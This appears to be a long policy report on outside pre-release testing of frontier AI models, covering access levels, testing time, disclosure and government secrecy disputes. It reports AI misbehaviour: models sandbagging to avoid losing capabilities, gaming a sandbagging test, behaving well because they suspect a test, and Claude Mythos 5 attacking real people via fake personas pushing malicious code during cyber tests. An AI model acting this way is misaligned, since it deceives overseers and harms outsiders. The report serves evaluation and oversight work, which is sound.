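These checks can make a score usable when shortcuts are few and reviewers can recognise them. When shortcuts are common on the hardest tasks, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the checks prevent a false conclusion but don't give the tester a usable measurement.

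### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, reasoned in one test that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" because it would be penalised for doing too well at physics.

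Testers look for sandbagging by asking similar questions under two conditions. In one, the model learns that a high score might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. In the other, it has no such reason to do badly. If it scores lower in the first condition, it is probably doing badly on purpose.

GPT-5.5 did not do this. It answered every question correctly in two of Apollo's tests under both conditions, and in a third it got 99.6% right despite an incentive to score below 50%. But in that third test, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52% of the samples with the incentive and 0% of those without it. Some of its reasoning described the test as a "sandbagging/deception eval". The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions, but weaker evidence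 that it would answer honestly if it believed the consequences were real.

A model's suspicions can also be wrong. Forkast reports that the next model, GPT-5.6, tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests but was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the relevant samples. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and can't correct the score by a fixed amount.

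### When a model suspects a test

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own figure of 43% for the model measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings and counted the audit transcripts in which awareness appeared to affect a concrete choice. The equivalent figures for three other recent Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%.

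There is a good argument that a model's awareness of being tested undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of capability. Suspecting a test doesn't give a model the skill to break into a network. The model might look for a shortcut, but reviewers may find that in the logs, and a genuine success is still evidence of the skill. In a test of behaviour, the model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, and its log can look the same as that of a model that always behaves well.

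In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people during one of UK AISI's cyber tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

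GPT-5 and o3 show that capability tests can also mislead. A low score for a dangerous skill could be falsely reassuring if the model had held back. Testers can investigate a low score by removing the incentive to do badly, trying harder to elicit the skill, or comparing the result with other benchmarks. They have fewer ways to investigate good behaviour, because they can't easily observe what the model would do if it were sure nobody was testing it.

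Bad behaviour is informative even when a model suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

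METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether such models were behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour.

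Testers could at least measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no information about the size or direction of this effect. The obvious method is to compare runs in which the model was suspicious with runs in which it wasn't, but at a suspicion rate of 96%, a test with 500 scenarios would have only 20 without suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 20, the Wilson interval for its rate of misbehaviour would still run from 0% to about 16%. Those 20 scenarios might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being less tempting. Dubois and colleagues suggest comparing awareness in tests with awareness in real use, which would show whether a model is suspicious only during tests or most of the time.

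## How testing before release works and how much access testers need

Outside testers need the developer's permission to use a model before its release. They also need permission to switch off its safeguards, read its reasoning or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. What they can find out therefore depends heavily on the terms they agree with the developer.

### The 2024 agreements and joint tests

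AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. In April it agreed with its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. According to MeriTalk, the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published the results of another, of OpenAI's o1. They tested "a version of" o1 on biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the length of access only as "a limited period", so readers can't tell whether the testers had days or weeks.

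OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, the same day as its safety report on the model. The report, *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the government tests but leaves out their results, which UK AISI announced on 18 December. Customers who used o1 before then could not see the results, though OpenAI may well have seen them privately before it decided to release the model.

### The renegotiated American agreements

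On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its older agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

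The agreements cover tests before and after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST does not break down the total, so it is unclear how many took place early enough to influence a release.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where specialists could use secret material, such as details of a weapon, that they could not type into a company's ordinary system.

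The announcement sets no minimum testing time and no rule on publication. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public.

UK AISI also has voluntary arrangements, and by October 2024 it had carried out several pre-release tests. It announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI's announcement.

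### One arrangement from contract to draft

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators, which show in more detail how an arrangement works. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes what the company supplies at each stage.

The evaluator first signs a non-disclosure agreement that covers what OpenAI tells the evaluator, the work the evaluator produces, and the terms of the contract itself. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with credits for using its models, though some decline. The credits matter because a long test of an agent can use hundreds of millions of tokens. Payment never depends on the result.

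OpenAI then provides the model, often as an early checkpoint, a version saved before OpenAI finishes it. For GPT-5, outside groups used checkpoints to test how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack computers. OpenAI also gave the groups some of its own results to show where it expected the model to have improved.

The groups testing biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards. For a version "without safeguards", the developer may turn off only the filters that check requests and answers, so the model may still refuse because of its training. The developer may instead provide a "helpful-only" model, which lacks that training and will answer any request. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of developers, treats these as separate levels of access. A tester whose version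 has only the filters turned off could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

Several groups could also read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. UK AISI could not do so when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research, though it had the full reasoning of three Anthropic models (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It also studied whether the models could distinguish a test from real use, and a model's reasoning is some of the best evidence on that. Its conclusions about GPT-5 therefore rest on less evidence than those about the Anthropic models.

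OpenAI reviews the evaluator's draft for confidentiality and accuracy and must approve it in writing. One of the excerpts exempts results from a publicly available version, but results from an unreleased version need permission. Developers are unlikely to release a helpful-only model, so OpenAI keeps the most control over results from the tests that required the deepest access. Another clause ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after this review, but outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, OpenAI turned down.

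### Flaws that testers found and developers fixed

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, its open-weight models, is the best-documented example of a developer acting on outside advice. Before release, OpenAI wanted to know whether a criminal could make the models dangerously good at biology or hacking by fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples). Few outsiders had the equipment to try this, so OpenAI did the training itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors.

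The assessors pointed out gaps, and OpenAI changed its fine-tuning procedure. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can see what happened to each one. But the assessors did not run the experiment themselves, and might have found other problems if they had.

After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards. The outcome was less clear in this case because the institute could not check their final version. An agreement could prevent this by reserving a few days for a retest.

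Tests after release can also expose flaws. During UK AISI's cyber tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic investigated this behaviour in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it published alongside UK AISI's own investigation. The incident also exposed a weakness in the test, because UK AISI had routinely given models internet access in its cyber tests. It no longer does.

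The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's work has strengthened safeguards and helped companies make release decisions. The first claim is easier to support, since developers changed a safeguard or a method for GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss. There is much less public evidence of outside tests delaying a release. The main exception is VandeHei's account of the NSA.

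### Three levels of access

Agreements often promise "appropriate" or "sufficient" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make such promises more precise. These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which have a similar name but are for company-wide audits.

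| Level | What testers get | Errors it helps prevent | Security risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers, sometimes its reasoning or a version without safeguards; basic facts about its setup and protections | Missing an obvious danger before release; mistaking a refusal for inability | A tester could misuse a version without safeguards |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also word probabilities, some internal signals and fine-tuning; details of the developer's test methods and filters | Missing an ability that appears only after further training; imprecise scores | Clues to the model's size and design; leaks of ways around the safeguards |
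| AL3, "white-box" | Also full access to the model's internal workings; full internal test reports and details of the training data | Missing behaviour that no question brings out; accepting a misleading claim by the developer | A tester could reconstruct parts of the model, or possibly its weights |

The authors suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a model with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 for a very large advance or when the release decision depends on the result. The developer would usually judge which case applies, as with the Frontier Model Forum's advice on when to involve outsiders.

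AL2 can give better measurements because testers can see word probabilities. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A tester with AL1 access sees one answer at a time and has to repeat the question many times to estimate the 70%, while a tester who can see the probabilities can read that figure directly. In the earlier example of a model that scored 62% on 200 questions, using the probabilities would cut the standard error from 3.4 to 3.0 points, as much as an unlimited number of repeat runs would. This method works well only when the answer is a single letter or word, so it would not help much with an agent that takes hundreds of steps to break into a network.

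Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but does not normally show. It is especially useful for testing open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it too. But the fine-tuning examples a tester uses to get past a model's safeguards would also help an attacker who stole them.

With AL3, testers can look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, or change that activity and see how the model's behaviour changes. This may become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to also be better at hiding when they recognise a test, and reading their answers and reasoning would then no longer be enough.

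Developers can give testers deeper access without handing over the weights. Testers can send instructions to the developer's servers and receive only the measurements they request, or they can work at the company's offices. Developers can also record what testers do and give them accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues think such precautions can probably make the security risks manageable. They add that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often voluntarily undergo outside assessments. That argument is weak, because companies that find the current, mostly shallow access worthwhile would not necessarily gain from AL3.

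### What testers need to know about the model

To interpret some results, testers need information about the model as well as access to it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looked impressive, but online forums contain many TikZ drawings of animals, and GPT-4 may have trained on them. A tester can't tell how much of such a result comes from reasoning and how much from imitation without knowing what was in the training data.

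Developers can share very different amounts of information about their own tests. At the low end, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, which was better than nothing, but METR had to take it on trust. A developer could instead describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over complete reports and transcripts. From these reports, an evaluator might notice that the developer had tested a model only with its safeguards on, which would make it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. More information can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators who know how a product will work are less likely to overestimate what its users can do.

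### How much time evaluators get

Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues report one week for Claude Sonnet 4. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. All three periods are well short of the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The 30-day limit in the US executive order is about the same length as those 20 business days.

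Evaluators given three weeks or less can try obvious attacks and run familiar benchmarks, but they rarely have time to design a new test, build a better harness or repeat failed runs. METR's normal procedure takes at least one to two weeks, so a one-week testing period may end before METR knows whether its score is usable.

The number of days is only a rough guide to what evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so more days mean more hours of expert work. But a large institute with a ready-made cyber range and generous usage limits might learn more in a week than a small group could in a month. The time needed also depends on what the test is meant to show. UK AISI developed its jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours, but that would have been far too little time to support a claim that no such jailbreak existed.

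Longer testing periods take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change during the test, so evaluators may end up testing a version nobody will use. Developers could give evaluators an early checkpoint for most of the period and the final version for the last few days. Evaluators could develop their methods on the checkpoint, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. This would work only if the developer released that version without further changes.

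### Why testers need privacy from developers

Developers are not the only ones with secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* describes the conflict with sets. Let $P_D$ be the information the developer $D$ wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information the evaluator $E$ needs from the developer. $P_E$ and $R_D$ are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when

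$$P_D\cap R_E\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad P_E\cap R_D\neq\varnothing$$

Evaluators and developers each need something that the other wants to keep secret. For example, an evaluator may need to look inside the model. When the evaluator tests a version without safeguards, the developer wants to record everything the evaluator asks it, in case someone misuses that version, but those records would contain the evaluator's test questions.

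If a developer keeps a tester's questions, they could end up in its next model's training data, even by accident. This is one reason testers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and kept the fully private part off OpenAI's servers. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows exactly how a tester will calculate the score can train a model to do well on that measure without making the model safer.

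The developer could also give evaluators a different model from the one it plans to sell. A more cautious version would do better in a safety test, while customers might prefer a more helpful one. The paper suggests making such a switch easier to detect by giving each version an identification number that reveals nothing about its design. Evaluators would still need a way to confirm that the number belonged to the model they were testing.

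OpenAI offers "zero-data retention" to evaluators who need it, which means it does not store what they send, but evaluators have to trust the company to keep that promise. Sealed computing environments like the one Google used in its double-blind pilot would require less trust, but so far developers and evaluators have tried them only with small models.

### The request to let American agencies test first

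In September 2026 the US government interfered with UK AISI's access to American models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute access. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that similar American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing.

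The explanation came three weeks later, in a Politico story of 24 September by Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), they reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

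The administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not stopped UK AISI from testing earlier models, since it had worked with Anthropic on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The request may also have affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

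On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, so companies could again give UK AISI new models before release. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had immediately commented, according to Reuters' summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But UK AISI's later work supports the report. The institute has published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it had not received. It also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do.

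The security argument has some merit, because a model that can find flaws in American networks might find them for anyone with access. But it is a weak reason to keep a model from a close ally's testing institute, which already handles such models and helps find their flaws. Testing in sequence would also leave UK AISI less than two weeks if a developer finished a model six weeks before release and American agencies took 30 days. Testing at the same time would avoid this and let the two governments compare results before release.

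### What would show that more access changes conclusions

The case for giving testers deeper access depends on whether it changes their conclusions. There is already good evidence for letting them see the model's reasoning, which is easy to provide. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.5's answers looked honest, but its reasoning showed that it often suspected it was being tested.

The evidence for AL3 is harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internal workings exposed dangerous abilities that testers had missed when they only asked it questions. This is a serious warning for an open-weight model, since any user could carry out the same attack. Users of a closed model can't do this unless someone steals the weights, so a developer could accept the finding and still reasonably release the model if the weights are well secured.

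An experiment could test the value of access more directly. A team of evaluators would start with AL1, record whether it thought the model had crossed a danger threshold, and seal that conclusion. It would then do the same with AL2 and AL3. The team might change its conclusion just because it had more time, so a second team would work for the same period with only AL1 access. If the first team changed its conclusion much more often than the second across many models, the added access would be the likely reason.

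The organisers should deliberately hide abilities in some of the models and leave the others without any hidden abilities. They would then know the right answers and could count false alarms as well as missed dangers. UK AISI has already used such a game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A negative result would be convincing only if the game included many models.

Evaluators could also collect evidence during their ordinary work. At the end of each assessment, they could list the findings they would have missed with only the access a customer has, and the developer could record whether any of those findings changed its safeguards or release date.

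## What a report must disclose and what may stay secret

Evaluators who get enough access to a model must still decide how much to disclose about how they tested it. Nobody can check a score published without details or judge how widely it applies, but publishing everything may reveal a method of attack or spoil the test for later models.

### What an adequate report contains

Several groups have proposed lists of what to disclose. OpenAI's playbook for outside testers ends with one. Canada's AI safety institute wrote one for evaluators of every kind, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, posted on the website of the country's innovation department (ISED). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models, starting with benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras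 and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers.

| What to disclose | OpenAI | Canada | STREAM | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim the test should support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The exact system tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The budget | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| The elicitation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
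| Checks for cheating, refusals and other distortions | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Statistical uncertainty | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on the evaluator's access | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Who paid, and other conflicts of interest | No | Yes | No | No |

Under all of them, a report should state the claim and the exact system, meaning the model's version and settings, not just a product name. OpenAI's list is the most thorough on harnesses and cheating, but it leaves out error margins and the evaluator's financial ties to the developer. Those ties matter because OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum standard, covers both funding and limits on access. A good report would include everything in the table and, where that is safe, the result for each question, so that readers can make paired comparisons with other models.

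STREAM is the most demanding of the lists. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to give an example question, describe the human experts they compared the model with, state how long they had to interpret the results before release, and report any notable disagreements about what the results mean. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a bad test. That would still be useful, because readers could see that the test was bad.

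Even the format of the questions can change a conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test that OpenAI ran in a format where the model picks one correct answer. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later used the format they recommend, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated its format but did not warn readers that an easier format might hide progress.

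### How current reports fall short

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question or full details of the elicitation, and none stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published these reports. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

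Developers could fill some of these gaps by copying each other. For the virology test, Google gave error margins but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no error margins. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Google had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it performed at an expert's level.

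Academic papers often leave out even more. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers published since January 2022 that tested named language models, and obtained the full text of about a quarter of them. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Only 1.2% disclosed every applicable setting that Gringras and Salahshoor checked. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor might therefore read that AI fails at diagnosis when the study had tested one small, cheap model with reasoning turned off.

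The study also found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, so the researchers usually had to assume that the models were tested 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave median gaps between 3.8 and 14.8 points, and among the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the gap was only 3.5. The evidence of poor disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence about the size of the gap.

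Some papers disclosed so little that it was hard to tell which model they had tested. Gringras and Salahshoor classed 185 papers from 2026 as testing nothing better than GPT-3.5, but only 33 of those named the model. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor do not accuse anyone of bad faith, and they did not check whether a better model would have changed any paper's result.

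One paper suggests that journals reject submissions that omit any of three facts: the exact model version, whether the claim is about the best AI or a particular tier of models, and whether reasoning was on. Disclosing all three would take about two sentences. The paper's separate checklist specification would instead have journals reject submissions for a missing version or test date, and the two rules have not yet been reconciled. The final rule should include the test date, since its absence caused much of the uncertainty in the paper's own study.

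### One result reported twice

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. A poor report might read:

> Model X scored 58% on a laboratory test, and human experts scored 64%. AI can't yet match experts at this work, so the risk is low.

A better report of the same test might read:

> This test measures whether Model X can give a beginner the help that a laboratory specialist would give. Before testing, the evaluator registered that a score below 45% would be strong evidence that it can't, and that a higher score would mean that more tests were needed. The evaluator used the 3 March version with high reasoning, a simple harness, no web access and the content filters off, and allowed 50,000 tokens per answer. The model answered 120 questions five times each and scored 58% (95% interval: 50% to 66%). Fifteen specialists averaged 64%. The model refused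 nine questions every time, and these count as failures. Without them, it scored 63%. Scores were still rising at the token limit. Two people read a sample of the logs and found no shortcuts. The developer gave the evaluator eight days of access, paid a fixed fee and checked the draft for confidential details. Because the score was above 45%, the result does not rule out that the model can give this help.

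A developer who saw only the short version might release the model without extra safeguards. The longer version, still only a paragraph, shows that the model passed the threshold for further testing and that refusals account for most of its gap with the specialists. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

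### Registering the plan before testing

The 45% threshold is convincing only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the score. Otherwise, an evaluator who wanted a reassuring result could see the 58% and decide that only scores above 60% matter. Evaluators prevent this by registering a plan, which means filing a dated description of the test somewhere it can't be altered. The plan includes the tasks, the number of runs, the thresholds and how refusals and cheating will be handled. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the rule on cheating can matter.

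Registration also makes it harder to hide tests with unwelcome results. If a developer pays for five tests and publishes only the three most reassuring, a public list of registered plans would show that two are missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about earlier model versions that evaluators tested but did not report on.

Evaluators can't plan everything in advance, because elicitation involves trying things out. They can explore and tune first, then register the plan for the final test before running it. They can also depart from the plan if they report the change. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their study and list their departures from the plan, such as switching to a cheaper language model for reading the papers and leaving out several analyses. They also report a failed prediction, which they could not quietly drop because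 they had registered it. They had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to test models further behind the best, but found no clear difference.

If a plan for testing a dangerous ability is too sensitive to publish, evaluators can instead publish its hash, a short code calculated from the plan's file. Anyone who later sees the plan can recalculate the code, and if even one character has changed, the codes won't match. Evaluators should add random text to the file so that nobody can find the plan by guessing its contents and checking the code. They should also register all their hashes in one public place. Otherwise, they could file several plans and reveal only the most convenient one.

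### What is worth keeping secret

ISED recommends openness by default but accepts three main reasons to withhold details: a dataset may contain instructions for making a weapon, people can copy a successful jailbreak, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data. According to ISED, evaluators would have to withhold a large share of their questions to reduce this contamination substantially, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

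But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors like those in the airline benchmark. Trust is another reason to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck for years obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx.

Evaluators can resolve much of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy by considering each part of a report separately. A jailbreak prompt helps attackers, but the number of questions, the error margin, the days of access and the evaluator's fee do not. UK AISI reported how often two OpenAI models broke into its Zero Energy network and what defences the network lacked, but a criminal could not learn from this how to break in. Sometimes the conclusion itself is dangerous, as it was when AI companies told the NSA about their progress on breaking encryption. That is less common, and once a model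 is public, attackers can discover much of what it can do for themselves.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo, relaying a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

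Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He supported the NSA's role in testing and asked only that officials allow CAISI to publish "to the extent possible", which left officials to decide what was possible.

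The pause seems to have been partial, since NIST's website lists later assessments of two Chinese models. If CAISI now publishes only on Chinese models, Americans can read their government's findings about foreign products but not about the ones most of them use. Concern about misuse justifies removing attack methods from a report, but not withholding scores and their error margins, which CAISI used to publish.

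### The dispute over the White House framework

The White House has also refused to publish its framework for reviewing new models before release. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group argues that officials now choose which companies can release their products, and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

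Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also criticized the secrecy, calling it "baffling", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September, Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked the White House to release the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

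Protect Democracy narrowed its request that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index sent with the government's letter lists the seven-page framework, a draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government cited national security, confidential business information and legal privilege, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

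The government has a fairly good case for withholding the messages about partners. It drew the names from companies' confidential customer lists, and thieves would like to know who has early access to a powerful hacking tool. Its case for withholding the whole framework is weaker, because officials have already briefed companies on it. Axios also points out that the executive order classifies the cyber benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. If the framework mentions the threshold, officials could black that out. The public order already sets out the framework's main terms, so the government's claim that it can't separate out any part for release is hard to believe.

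The index reveals that the earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials had apparently begun approving partners before they finished the rules.

### Redactions, outside reviewers and delays

Redaction works well when only the details are dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample biology question with the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of answer the test requires, and a note gives the question's difficulty relative to the other questions. Redaction works less well when the evidence itself is secret, as in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

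In such cases, a reviewer allowed to see everything can publish a statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its statement in their report. To be useful, the statement has to be specific about what the reviewer read, which results the reviewer reproduced, whether the developer's conclusion follows, and where the reviewer and developer disagreed. The reviewer should also control the wording, apart from a check for secrets. CAISI would be the obvious reviewer for American developers, but it may not be able to make such statements during the pause.

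Cleared reviewers could do the same for the NSA's classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposed federally funded research centres as assessors, and these centres could publish a yearly summary of how many models the government reviewed, how many it delayed and whether it applied the same rules to each developer. With so few developers, people might guess which model a number refers to, but that seems a minor drawback because customers would often notice a delayed model anyway.

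Secrecy can also have a time limit. ISED distinguishes three audiences: developers, who need full details of a flaw to fix it; trusted bodies such as governments; and the public. An evaluator could tell the developer at once and publish after the fix, or on a fixed date if the developer does nothing. *Evaluation Cards* proposes that evaluators report when each audience received the results. Readers could then see whether a delay gave the developer time to fix a flaw or only withheld bad results until after the launch.

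## How to keep a test from affecting real systems

A cyber test can harm outsiders before anyone has written a report on it. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models being tested had acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test.

The risk comes from how testers measure what an attacker could do. They switch off the developer's cyber classifiers (filters that block help with hacking) and sometimes connect the model to the internet, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Even very rare behaviour will therefore appear eventually.

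### The incidents of July 2026

UK AISI's incident happened while it was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the task across ten runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of the supply-chain attack by Mythos 5, in which one agent invented people to vouch for harmful code it tried to add to a public software project. A project maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. It ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

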